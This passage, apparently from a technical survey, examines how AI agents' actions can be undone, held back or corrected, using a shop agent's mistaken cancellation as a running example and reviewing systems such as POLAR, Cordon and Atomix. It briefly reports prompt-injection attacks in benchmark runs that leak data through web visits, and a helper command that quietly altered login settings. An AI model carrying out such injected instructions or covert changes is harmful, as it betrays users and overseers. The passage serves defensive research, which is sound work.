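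These experiments produced several counterexamples, any one of which is enough to refute a claim that an undo always works. They can't show how often undoing an agent's action destroys other people's work, because Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims and ran them on small made-up files on one machine. The writers took turns, so nobody changed a file during an undo. The test program did all the saving and merging, which the classification software does not do.

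### The steps of the wrong order

The classes are meant for use before a call, but the shop can apply the same criteria again when its reviewer finds the mistake.

| Step | At 2 pm | At 6 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | R0 | R0 |
| Cancelling order 5817 | R1 if the agent may reopen orders and the goods aren't yet back on sale | R2 if the shop can supply the same lamps at a known cost, otherwise R3 |
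| Refunding $400 | R2 while the shop can withdraw the request | R3 once the customer has the money |
| Emailing the customer | R4 | R4 |

The refund is not R1 even in the first minute, because the payment company has already received the request and begun to act on it. By 6 pm the shop needs the customer's cooperation to recover the money. The shop can reopen the cancelled order in a minute if the lamps are still on the shelf, but it has to negotiate with someone if another buyer has them and the manufacturer has stopped making them.

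The order the agent should have cancelled has no row because the agent did nothing to it, and a scheme for classifying actions can't be used to find omissions.

The email gets the strictest class, although it is the step most shops would worry about least. Under the suggested policy, the agent could write to a customer only if a person had authorized it. A shop could reasonably authorize one kind of message in advance, with fixed wording like that of the desk-lamp email. Nobody can recall that email either, but its statement about 2 pm stays true whatever the reviewer finds.

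### How well the labels hold up

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. Sufi then rated a sample of 150 tools himself, including every tool labelled R1 or R2, and left two undecided for lack of evidence.

| Class | Tools with this label | Labels Sufi rated | Labels he agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
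| R0 | 333 (62.1%) | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 (5.8%) | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 (3.4%) | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 (7.3%) | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 (21.5%) | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 536 | 148 | 75 |

Over half of the tools that change anything are in R4, but agents may rarely call them, so irreversible actions may still be rare. Anthropic roughly estimated that 0.8% of its business customers' calls were irreversible. Tool counts can also understate how often agents use a type of tool. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein in which tools that act on outside systems grew from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

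Sufi agreed with 75 of the 148 labels he rated. This was not an independent check, because he is a coauthor and approved an AI's proposals in batches for 139 of the ratings. He agreed with 58 of the 68 labels at the two ends of the scale (R0 and R4), but with only 17 of the 80 in between. He kept one of the 31 tools labelled R1 in that class and moved the other 30 to stricter classes. Waghmare and Sufi trace the disagreements partly to different assumptions about who might see a change and who can reverse it. A reviewer who knows only a tool's description has to guess at both. A wrong R1 label does the most damage, because the agent acts before anyone checks.

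The Model Context Protocol lets a server's developer attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, indicating whether it only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside a closed system. If the developer leaves the hints out, each defaults to the riskier answer. The protocol's maintainers (2026) recommend using the hints to decide when to ask a user for confirmation, but warn that they enforce nothing. A developer can mark a tool as read-only and still have it delete files. Under the current schema, clients should therefore never base decisions about tools on hints from servers they don't trust.

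None of the four hints indicates whether a change can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints roughly into their own classes, for example by counting a tool that destroys things within a closed system as R3. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 got a different class from the one they had assigned. The hints gave a stricter class for 85 and a looser one for 33. No combination of hints yields R2, so every tool they had labelled compensable got a different class. More worryingly, the hints marked ten tools as read-only that Waghmare and Sufi had labelled irreversible. The comparison doesn't establish which classification is right, since their own labels are drafts.

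Many tools have no useful hints to translate. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 servers and found no hints on 58.8% of them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted 98,291 tools and found the "destructive" hint on 65.8%, a much higher share, though one publisher with many tools affects its totals. The hint has no meaning for tools that only read. Only 12.9% of all the tools counted had the hint and could do more than read, and it marked an operation as destructive on 3.1%.

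### Whether the classes reduce interruptions

Better labels might let a runtime interrupt people less, by asking only about actions that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi examined this using 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public benchmarks. For each recorded call, they worked out whether a given policy would have required the runtime to stop and ask a person.

Waghmare and Sufi compared a policy based on their classes with a simple rule that distinguishes reading from writing. Their policy also takes the whole session into account. Once an agent has read any data, the policy treats every later call that could send data out as R4, unless the operator has approved the destination. Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the simple rule would have led to 1,895 approval requests and their policy to 1,904, or about 1.6 per run for each. They report that their policy did not reduce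 the number of requests as they had hoped.

Saving copies beforehand hardly helped. In a simulation that covered calls that add text to a file, it removed only one request for approval from the runs without an attack. The agents in these benchmarks mostly change bookings, orders and phone accounts, and a saved copy can't lower the class of those actions.

In 29 of the runs where someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent, Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their new policy would have stopped to ask about that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a way to leak data. When they counted such visits as ordinary reading, the new policy's figure fell to 18. The runs were recordings, so nobody knows what the people would have answered or what the agents would have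 done next.

### Searching for an undo before the call

*POLAR*, a system by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), checks at each call whether the action can be undone, rather than relying on a label written in advance. Before the agent changes anything, *POLAR* searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change, and blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough.

The search uses a hand-written list of how the tools in a field relate to each other. One tool may exactly reverse another. A change may also be reversible only while some condition holds, which the program checks against the current data. Or a tool may compensate for another at a loss, such as a cancellation fee. The remaining entries mark tools that permanently use something up or affect the outside world, such as by sending an email.

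Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores *w*, the confidence of the person who wrote the entry. A conditional one scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A compensation scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), so an entry with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81. Irreversible steps score 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. A plan that changes a booking and then sends an email scores 0 because the email can't be unsent, even if the agent could easily change the booking back.

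Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, measuring how well the agents completed their tasks. Scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and field. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. There the program mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which are what customers contact a shop about. It would presumably have blocked both the mistaken cancellation of order 5817 and the correct one.

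The airline gains may have nothing to do with the search. In one variant, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact reversals, and the airline list contains none, so the program blocked nearly every change. One model still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full system. A weak agent may do better on these tasks when something prevents it from acting. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they never carried out any of the undo sequences the program found.

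The search has an advantage over a label because a reviewer can read the proposed sequence and see which step is weak. It also uses current data, so it can account for some circumstances that a fixed label misses. But it only covers circumstances at the time of the call. An undo that would work at 2 pm may be useless at 6 pm, after someone has bought the lamps.

### When a label is wrong

Both approaches depend on people's judgements about tools, and some of those judgements will be wrong. *Can You Undo It?* handles this by erring on the side of caution. It treats a tool without a label or trusted hints as R4, and it lowers the class of a particular request only when the request matches a rule for a narrow, known form. For example, a database request doesn't qualify just because it begins with SELECT, the command for reading, since it can still call a function that changes data.

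This default is a good way to handle unknown tools, though it leads to more requests for approval. It doesn't help when a tool has the wrong label, because the default never applies to that tool. In 67 of the 73 cases where Sufi disagreed with a label, he chose a stricter class. If he was right, most of the errors in the list are dangerous because they put tools in too lenient a class. POLAR has the same weakness, since it may approve a call if someone listed a way to reverse the tool but forgot to list its effect on the outside world.

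Checking that the software applies the labels correctly doesn't help either. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 such checks and all passed, but they had derived the expected answers from the same rules.

A better safeguard is to test the undo on a copy. Recording a change in Git was labelled R1 because a standard command reverses it. When Waghmare and Sufi tried that command partway through merging two lines of work, the files came back but Git lost its record that the merge was unfinished. The label therefore needs a condition that nobody had thought to include. The shop could test its cancellation tool the same way, by cancelling a trial order, selling the goods to a second trial customer, and then trying to reopen the first order.

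## What consistency means when an acknowledgement is withdrawn

Suppose the reviewer rejects the cancellation at 6 pm and a colleague reopens order 5817 a minute later. The shop's database is now correct, but the customer's email, the agent's notes and any resale of the lamps are still based on the cancellation.

Consistency after a withdrawal means agreement between four things: the state of the outside system, the agent's record of that state, the information people and programs received about it, and what they did in reliance on that information. Database engineers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean that a database's contents obey fixed rules, such as that the total on a bank's books equals the sum of its accounts. The shop's database obeyed its rules at 2 pm with the wrong order cancelled, and it still obeys them with the order reopened.

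The four things can agree again without anyone erasing what happened. Once the customer has read a correction, the 2 pm email does little further harm. Reliance is the hardest to repair, since the shop often can't find out how other people acted on the news.

### Atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability

In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) adapt the four ACID guarantees of database transactions to agents. They define an agentic transaction as a bounded series of steps towards a task. Each step consists of the text the model works from, the action it takes and the feedback it gets. The transaction commits only if the outcome meets the task's conditions and breaks no rule that must always hold. Otherwise, the system has to roll back the effects or compensate for them.

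*Atomicity* guarantees that either all of a transaction takes effect or none of it does. Sun and colleagues divide the agent's work into cycles in which it explores the data, runs code and validates the result. If validation fails, the system discards that cycle's file changes and conversation, and the agent tries again. For actions on outside systems, their definition of atomicity covers only "recoverable" effects, so it excludes the shop's email.

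Sun and colleagues' definition of *consistency* requires only that the committed outcome fit the user's goal, the constraints and the evidence, even if the model reasons differently on every run. One of their checks uses a small language model to score how probable the agent's decision looks with and without the evidence. The score is the exponential of the average log-probability of the decision's tokens (the fragments of text a model works with), so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 score about 0.43. If the evidence hardly raises the score, the decision probably didn't come from the evidence, and the system orders a retry. This might catch an order number the agent invented, but not one it had already miscopied into its summary of the evidence.

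*Isolation* means that transactions running at the same time have the same result as if they had run one after another. Agents can interfere with each other through shared notes and half-finished files as well as through database records. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a separate environment for each agent when agents try rival solutions, and periodic merging when they build something together. Their system also keeps failed attempts out of the agent's memory. In the shop, isolation would have to last the four hours until the reviewer's verdict, which is an extremely long time to keep other users away from a database record.

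A committed change must also survive a crash, a property called *durability*. For agents, Sun and colleagues extend this to the evidence behind the change and the information needed for recovery, so that people can reconstruct what happened even when the model's conversation is gone. Anyone who withdraws an acknowledgement needs such a record to find the notes and messages that repeated the mistake. *Always-On Agents* similarly says that an operator must be able to trace commitments to outsiders back to the stored information that authorized them.

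Sun and colleagues tested their system on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks. It scored 74.6 out of 100, compared with 64.0 for Claude Code running the same model, Qwen3.5-397B, but took 22.8 coding steps per task to Claude Code's 9.4. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the lead shrank to 3.2 points and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. Most relevant here, the score on the environmental-science tasks fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when the researchers let failed attempts remain in the agent's files and memory.

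That result is a good reason to clear failed work out of an agent's workspace. But the tasks only required answers from files, so the agents had no emails to recall and nobody had relied on a provisional result. The experiments didn't test compensation either. It is still unknown whether the system could withdraw something that outsiders had already seen.

### Who may rely on a provisional result

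Database theory describes precisely how one transaction can rely on another within a single database. Suppose transaction A raises the stock of lamps from 0 to 2 but has not committed. Transaction B reads the 2, sells both lamps and commits. If A then fails, the database restores the count to 0, and B has sold lamps that were never available. The database is left with two unacceptable options. It can let the sale stand, although it relied on a withdrawn number, or undo the sale and break the guarantee that committed transactions are permanent.

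The solution is *recoverability*, the rule that a transaction that has read another's result may commit only after the other has committed. B can read the 2 and prepare the sale, but it can't commit before A does. If A fails, the database also cancels B and any unfinished transaction that read B's results. This *cascading abort* wastes work, but it doesn't undo any committed transaction.

A stricter rule prevents the cascade by letting transactions read only committed data. B then sees no lamps until A commits.

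Isolation alone would not have prevented the bad sale. Running A and then B gives the same result as overlapping them, so the overlapping run passes a check for isolation. The problem arises only because A fails after B has committed.

Both rules cover only reliance that passes through the database. If a person reads A's result on a screen and types it into B, the database has no record of the connection. A system can prevent this by withholding output until the commit, as Mohammadi and colleagues do with agents' emails. That doesn't work when the transaction can't commit without an answer from the person. An agent that asks a customer "Two lamps have just become available, would you like them?" has to reveal the provisional result to get a reply.

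### The resold lamps

Suppose order 5817 was for the shop's last two lamps, and the shop also uses a second agent for sales. The right-hand column of the table shows what would have happened if the sale had waited for the reviewer.

| Time | Action | What it relied on | If the sale had waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 pm | The support agent cancels order 5817, and the stock count rises from 0 to 2 | A misread order number | The same |
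| 3:10 pm | The sales agent sells both lamps, takes $400 and emails a confirmation | The stock count | The agent reserves the lamps and takes no money before 6 pm |
| 3:30 pm | The second buyer cancels an order with another shop | The confirmation | The buyer knows the sale is uncertain and can keep the other order |
| 4:30 pm | The warehouse packs the lamps | The sale | The warehouse has nothing to pack yet |
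| 6:00 pm | The reviewer rejects the cancellation | The first customer's message | The agent drops the reservation and tells the second buyer |

Two customers now have a claim to the same lamps, although the database followed the recoverability rule throughout. The cancellation committed at 2 pm, so the sales agent read committed data at 3:10. But the shop's decision became final only four hours later, when the reviewer looked at it. The rule protects the shop only if the sale waits for the reviewer rather than the database. The shop could mark the freed lamps as "pending review" and let its sales system accept only reservations for them.

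Recoverability would have stopped the sale and the packing, but not the second buyer from cancelling the other order, because that happened outside the shop's systems. Only a truthful message could have prevented the cancellation, for example "We have reserved two lamps for you and will confirm by 6 pm".

This rule delays the buyer by 2 hours and 50 minutes, or perhaps a day if the warehouse misses the courier. Under the stricter rule, the lamps would not have appeared for sale until 6 pm. The buyer would have seen "out of stock" and probably gone elsewhere, but the shop would have had no reservation to withdraw. Under either rule, if the shop cancels 50 orders a day and gets one wrong, it delays the resale of goods from 49 correct cancellations to protect one customer. If the shop has enough lamps to supply both customers, it needs neither rule.

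Neither rule would have stopped the $400 refund, which relied on the misread order number, not the stock count. The shop would have to hold the refund separately.

### Correcting the agents' records

The agents' notes also have to agree with the outside system, and they can become wrong even before a reviewer is involved. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, describe an agent that records "order placed" before the database has confirmed the order. If the transaction then fails, the false note remains. To prevent this, they have the database store a receipt in the same transaction as the change, so that neither can exist without the other. The agent updates its record only when it receives the receipt. Their prototype, which also checks whether the information behind a change is still valid, prevented every anomaly they introduced in tests and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds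 per commit.

In the shop, the receipt for the cancellation would have been genuine. The support agent would need a second receipt for the reviewer's verdict, and until that arrives, its notes should describe the cancellation as provisional.

Editing a mistake out of the agent's history after the verdict can backfire, as Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents at 319 points where one had entered a wrong value in a planning task, and had two other models continue the work. When a note identified the error and gave the correct value, 66% of the next few entries ended up right, compared with 51% for an equally long note without useful content. When the history was rewritten to show that the agent had entered the correct value, the share was 44%, compared with 50% for the unedited history, because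 the wrong value was still in the system and the models had less reason to look for it.

The two edits differed in other ways, such as who appeared to have written them, so the explanation isn't settled, but a second experiment also supports it. In simulated everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues removed the effect of a database change and varied the reply the agent had received. The models completed 45% of tasks when the reply reported a failure and 28% when it reported a success. A success message helped when the change was actually in place.

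The researchers created these mismatches on purpose, but some also occur unprompted. Of the 1,074 runs in the planning test that agents declared finished, 393 left a wrong value in the system, even though the agent's own receipt had confirmed that value. The shop should therefore keep the original entry and add a dated note: "Order 5817 was cancelled by mistake and reopened at 6:01 pm." If nobody has reopened the order yet, the note has to make that clear.

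When several agents share a memory, each of them may use the withdrawn fact. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports an experiment in which one agent acted on a revoked policy and a reviewing agent answered a separately worded question about what the policy required. The reviewer was a poor safeguard because it drew on the same memory. It agreed with the first agent in 81.7% of cases, and in 96.3% when the memory also contained the first agent's decision. Filtering revoked entries out of the shared memory reduced the unsafe choices to 0 of 810, which was clearly safer than expecting each agent to notice that a fact was out of date.

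The agents must then stop any pending actions that depended on the mistake and leave the rest alone. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tested this on 350 made-up scenarios. Three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, received a list of planned actions, the conditions each action needed, and news that some condition no longer held. They withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have. Current large models may do much better, but an ordinary program can follow a list of dependencies, so the shop has little reason to use a language model for this. Stopping pending actions does nothing about actions that have already taken effect.

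*CoAgent* divides the work between the runtime and the model. When new data may contradict something an agent relied on, the runtime notifies the agent, and the model decides whether its plan needs correcting. When changes have arrived in the wrong order, the runtime reverses and reapplies them itself. This division is sensible because restoring an agreed order doesn't require judgement, while deciding whether a change matters to a plan can.

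### Weaker promises

Hiding every provisional result for four hours would be impractical for many shops, but they can make a weaker promise. The table lists the promises from weakest to strongest.

| Promise | What the outside service must provide | What can still go wrong with the lamps |
|---|---|---|
| No duplicates | Recognition of repeated requests | The shop cancels the wrong order, though only once |
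| Eventual correction | A way to look up the current state, and a way to reverse or offset the change | The correction comes after the lamps have reached the second buyer |
| Correction within a stated time | The same, with a reliable limit on how long each step takes | The shop corrects its stock on time, but the second buyer hears nothing |
| Notice of withdrawal to everyone told | A list of everyone who received the result, and a way to reach them | The second buyer has already cancelled the other order |
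| No one sees provisional results | A way to prepare a change invisibly, then confirm or drop it | The second buyer finds no lamps and goes elsewhere |

A stronger promise doesn't automatically include the weaker ones. A shop could notify everybody of a withdrawal and still pay the same refund twice. The first promise, that an action takes effect only once, usually depends on an idempotency key, which is especially important when the runtime restarts an agent.

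Eventual correction is a weak promise because it has no deadline. It often relies on compensation (database researchers call a series of steps with prepared compensations a *saga*). Adding a time limit makes the promise much more useful to the customer, but the limit can't be shorter than the time the slowest service needs. If the payment company needs five days to return money, the shop can't promise to correct any mistake by 6 pm, but it may be able to promise to tell the customer by then whether it made one.

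Notifying everyone is hard because the shop may not know which notices the payment company has sent, and the customer may have forwarded the shop's email. In practice, the shop can promise to notify only the people and programs it told directly.

Many services let others see that an item is on hold but not buy it, instead of hiding the provisional result completely. *Building on Quicksand* (Helland and Campbell, 2009) describes how online ticket sellers mark a seat as "available", "purchase pending" or "purchased", and return a pending seat to sale if the buyer doesn't pay within a few minutes. Without the time limit, buyers could block the best seats without paying. The freed lamps could have a similar pending state, but it would have to last until the reviewer's verdict.

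### Memories, guesses and apologies

Helland and Campbell, who worked at Microsoft, made the best-known case for answering early and accepting some mistakes. They wrote about systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. A computer that waits for the other copies before it answers keeps the user waiting, but one that answers at once may crash before it has passed on the work. The computer that answers early acts only on what it has recorded so far (its *memories*), so each answer is a *guess*. When a guess is wrong, the business owes somebody an *apology*.

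Businesses worked this way long before computers. In one of Helland and Campbell's examples, you deposit a $100 cheque from your brother-in-law, and the bank immediately raises your balance from $1,000 to $1,100. When the cheque bounces, the bank deducts the $100 plus a $30 fee.

Helland and Campbell point out that waiting doesn't remove the need for apologies. A bookseller can coordinate its stock records and promise the last copy to one customer, and a forklift can still run over the book. Since every business needs a way to apologize anyway, it may as well answer sooner and apologize when the answer turns out to be wrong. They recommend sending such problems to a person, and writing software for them only if handling them by hand becomes too expensive.

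This is a good argument for tolerating rare mistakes, but a shop that has to apologize every day, rather than once a month, will probably lose its customers. In Helland and Campbell's main case, a guess fails only if a computer crashes in the short interval before it copies its work. An agent's guess can fail whenever the agent misreads a request, which could happen far more often.

Helland and Campbell recommend guessing about some operations and coordinating on others. A bank might clear a cheque for less than $10,000 on the information at hand but check every copy of its records before clearing a larger one. A bookseller can promise a *Harry Potter* novel from a rough idea of its stock, but has to coordinate strictly before it sells its only Gutenberg Bible. They also advise making goods interchangeable where possible, as hotels do when they sell a type of room instead of room 301. Similarly,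 the shop can guess about lamps it can reorder, but should wait before it resells the last two of a discontinued model.

An apology is also inadequate after a disclosure, such as when an agent sends one customer's medical details to another. It doesn't help much either if it arrives after the person has acted on the acknowledgement. The second buyer can get the $400 back, but the other shop may have sold the lamps that the buyer gave up.

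The person who benefits from a guess may not be the one who bears the loss if it is wrong. In the cheque example, the bank decides how much risk to take by looking at your record rather than your brother-in-law's. Helland and Campbell explain in a footnote that yours is the only information the bank has, and that you are more likely than the bank to bear the loss. A shop that counts only its own refunds and apologies would underestimate the harm a wrong guess does, because it would leave out the second buyer's loss.

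## Holding effects back until they are confirmed

If the shop had held its 2 pm email until the reviewer had looked at the cancellation, the customer would not have received a false statement. Researchers worked on a version of this idea long before language models, because they wanted programs to recover from crashes without contradicting output already sent to people.

### The output commit problem

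A program that saves checkpoints can restart from the latest one after a crash, but it loses whatever it did since then. This does little harm unless someone outside has already seen the lost work. A printer, for example, cannot take back a printed character. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) uses "the outside world" for everything that cannot roll back. The *output commit problem* is that before a system sends output there, it must make sure that, after any later failure, it can recover the state that produced the output.

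For example, a cash machine pays out $200 from an account with $500 and crashes before it has saved the withdrawal. It restarts from an earlier checkpoint, in which the account still contains $500, but the customer has the $200. To prevent this, the machine has to save the withdrawal before it pays out.

Elnozahy and colleagues measure how long this caution delays output and how much the extra work slows the system down. Both depend on how the system records events that it couldn't reproduce by itself, such as the arrival of a message. In *pessimistic logging*, the program stops until the record is safely stored, and nobody sees the effects of the event before then. In *optimistic logging*, the program carries on while the system stores the record in the background, which makes normal running faster but recovery more complicated.

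The same rule can be extended to a late reviewer. The runtime then holds the agent's output until the state behind it is safe from a crash and a reviewer has approved that state. A disk nearly always confirms a write eventually, but a reviewer sometimes rejects the state, so the runtime needs a way to discard all the output it has held.

An agent may take dozens of further steps before the verdict, and many of them build on each other. The runtime therefore has to track which effects belong together. Two prototypes from 2026, Cordon and Atomix, do this in different ways.

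### Cordon holds a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that treats a task as one unit. In the paper's example, an agent investigates a system failure. It reads the system's logs, which happen to contain a secret key. It then summarizes them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable, but if the summary gives away the key, posting the message will reveal it to the channel.

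A check that examines one call at a time can't catch this reliably. Chen and colleagues argue that any check covers only part of what the agent has done, so if a harmful run and a harmless run look the same in that part, the check must give both the same result and will be wrong about one of them. Reading logs and posting to Slack are both permitted, and a check that examines only the Slack message may miss a reworded secret.

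Cordon handles the task in three phases. In the *prepare* phase, the agent works as usual, but its changes don't reach the real systems. Cordon writes file changes to *shadow state*, a private version of the files. The agent reads from this version, so it sees its own edits, while everyone else still sees the old files. Messages, network requests and other outward actions go into the outbox, a stored queue. Each entry records the destination, the content, the agent's authority to send it, an idempotency key and whether Cordon has released it. It also records which earlier results the content came from, so Cordon can trace the Slack message back through the summary to the logs.

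In the *validate* phase, Cordon checks all the held changes and messages together against what the user currently wants, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. One rule forbids any chain of results that leads from a secret to an unauthorized destination. An action that needs a person's approval stays in the outbox until that person decides.

The task then either commits or aborts. Chen and colleagues state the condition for a commit as:

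commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

A task may commit only if it satisfies the constraints in force at that moment, all its external effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still reverse its local writes and deletions. If the task commits, Cordon copies the shadow files into the real workspace and sends the approved messages. If it aborts, Cordon discards the files and cancels the messages.

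With such a runtime, the shop's refund and email would have waited in the outbox until 6 pm. Cordon's shadow state covers files and some settings, so the shop would have had to build a shadow version of its order database or hold the cancellation in the outbox too. When the reviewer rejected the task, the payment company and both customers would have heard nothing about it. But customers with correct cancellations would also have had to wait until 6 pm.

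### Restarting after a crash

A crash can interrupt a task in any phase, and the runtime must then determine what it has already sent. Wang and colleagues point out in their study of long agent runs that agent frameworks often keep no record of this. Just before a commit, Cordon writes a *manifest*, a list of the file changes, deletions and messages that the commit will include. After a restart, Cordon's next step depends on the last state it recorded.

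| Last recorded state | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record that a command has run | Aborts the task |
| Executing, with records for some commands | Leaves the task to a person, because it can't tell how far the commands got |
| Validating | Validates the task again |
| About to commit | Finishes the commit if the files still fit the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
| Committed, aborted or rolled back | Changes nothing, but deals with unfinished outbox entries |

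Messages that Cordon hasn't sent stay in the outbox, and cancelled ones stay cancelled. A message that it had started to send is harder to handle, because the crash may have come before or after the other service received it. Cordon sends it again only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it records the available information and leaves the case for an audit or for compensation. The shop might then pay a refund late but would be unlikely to pay it twice.

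The idempotency key in each outbox entry reduces duplicate writes but doesn't eliminate them. Wang and colleagues cite LIMBO, a benchmark of agents that repeat writes, in which a key on every write reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

### How well Cordon worked

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risky effect. The workflows combined nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as changing a sensitive file, leaking a secret in altered form or deleting a large number of files. In one workflow, a helper command that looked routine quietly added a line to the settings for remote login. An unprotected agent carried out the risky effect in all 45 cases. Adapted versions of existing defences, including isolated environments and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 in time, detected five only after the effect had occurred and missed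 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

This perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chen and colleagues built the test set themselves, chose the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, and wrote their own versions of the competing defences. Somebody else's test set would probably include risks they hadn't thought of. None of their five kinds of risk resembles the shop's mistake, where an agent takes a permitted action on the wrong order. Unless the shop added its own check against the customer's message, only the person who approves the outbox could have caught the mistake.

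Holding effects back did not stop agents from finishing ordinary work. On part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On part of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, both rates were 100%.

Chen and colleagues also report that tasks took 24.6% to 27.9% less time with Cordon, excluding time spent waiting for approval. They attribute the saving to risky runs that Cordon cut short, so a task with nothing to cut short would gain little. When they included the wait and approved every request, the average task took 31.35 seconds, 22.7% longer than the unprotected agent's 25.55 seconds. The average fell below the unprotected agent's only when they rejected the risky requests, which brought it to 23.64 seconds.

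These figures imply that approval took only about 12 or 13 seconds per task, while the rest of the work became six or seven seconds shorter. A reviewer who arrives after four hours adds 14,400 seconds. The headline figure excludes the time spent on approval, which would then be almost all of the customer's wait. Running the model would still cost less, because it used about a quarter fewer tokens.

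A long wait also creates problems that a half-minute test can't reveal. In four hours, a colleague may edit files the agent has changed in its shadow state, so the reviewer would be approving a change to an outdated version.

In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon rolled back work in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume correctly every time. Two standard Git commands took 11 to 12 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences in the files, partly because they ignore files that Git doesn't track. The task could not resume correctly in any trial with those commands. Adding a clean-up command allowed it to resume correctly in 12 of 15 trials, but Git still failed to restore changed file permissions.

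Cordon can roll back in 4.17 milliseconds because the changes never left the agent's workspace, so it only has to discard a private version of some files. The figure doesn't indicate how long it would take to recover a payment. Cordon also does much of the work beforehand. The prototype copies the working folder, except for some bulky subfolders, each time the agent runs a command, so a large project takes longer to start.

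### Atomix lets some effects go ahead

Cordon puts outward actions in the outbox, but an agent that books a holiday could hardly work that way, because it needs to know whether the hotel has a room before it pays for a flight. Atomix, a runtime by Mohammadi and colleagues, therefore divides tool calls into three classes. It lets the reservations go ahead but holds the traveller's confirmation email.

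| Class | Example | When the tool runs | If the task is abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Reserving a flight, hotel or car | At once | Atomix cancels the reservation, sometimes for a fee |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | At the commit | Atomix discards the stored write |
| Irreversible | Sending the confirmation email | At the commit | Atomix discards the stored call |

Suppose the agent has reserved the hotel and the car when the flight booking fails. Atomix cancels both reservations, starting with the later one, and deletes the unsent email confirming the holiday from its queue. The traveller may have to pay a cancellation fee but is never told that the holiday is booked.

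Developers assign the class in an *adapter*, a short piece of code that wraps each tool without changing it. The adapter also identifies the resources that a call reads or changes, such as a particular order, and supplies an idempotency key.

### Sealing and the frontier rule

An agent decides on its steps as it goes, so one successful call doesn't show whether the task is complete. If Atomix released the email as soon as the hotel confirmed, the flight booking might still fail a minute later. The *orchestrator*, the program that coordinates the agents, therefore has to *seal* each transaction, closing it to new effects, once every call has returned or been cancelled. If another effect arrives later, Atomix rejects it and aborts the whole transaction.

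A sealed transaction may still have to wait for other agents' work. Atomix gives work a number called an *epoch*, which fixes its place in the order. For each resource *r*, it also keeps a *frontier*, a counter that shows how far the earlier work on that resource has been settled. A transaction *T* may commit only when:

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*)

Here *R*(*T*) is the set of resources that *T* has read or may change, and *e*(*T*) is the highest epoch among its reads and effects. The orchestrator may raise frontier(*r*) to a given epoch only after every lower-epoch transaction that touches *r* has committed or aborted. A transaction therefore becomes final only when no earlier work can still change anything it relied on.

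The frontier rule would have helped with the resold lamps. Suppose the cancellation has epoch 7 and the sale has epoch 9, and both touch the stock of desk lamps. While the cancellation is unsettled, the frontier for the lamps can't reach 9, so the sale can't commit and the second buyer's confirmation stays in the queue. A sale of chairs with epoch 10 touches other stock and doesn't have to wait. If the shop treats the cancellation as unsettled until the reviewer gives a verdict, the lamp sale also waits for that verdict.

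Information can also go out of date while a transaction waits. Atomix records which version of each resource the transaction read. If an earlier transaction has since committed a change to one of those resources, Atomix aborts the waiting transaction and retries it with the new data.

None of these rules checks whether an action makes sense. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with 22 semantically invalid actions, it committed all of them. It committed none after they added a check that runs just before the commit. The shop's cancellation raised no error either, so Atomix on its own would have sent the false email.

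The reviewer's verdict could replace that additional check, but the experiments didn't include a reviewer who takes four hours. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that work on a busy resource has to queue, and that an agent that hangs can hold up others until the orchestrator stops waiting for it. A slow reviewer would similarly hold up every later sale of the lamps. All 200 test transactions got stuck when the researchers stopped the frontier from advancing, and all 200 committed in the wrong order when they advanced it too early. A shop therefore can't safely shorten the queue by advancing the frontier before the verdict.

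### How Atomix coped with faults

To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on 30 shop tasks from τ-bench and injected faults into tool calls with 30% probability. Sometimes the tool failed before it acted, and sometimes it acted but the reply was lost. They counted a task as a clean success only if the agent completed it without duplicates or half-undone changes.

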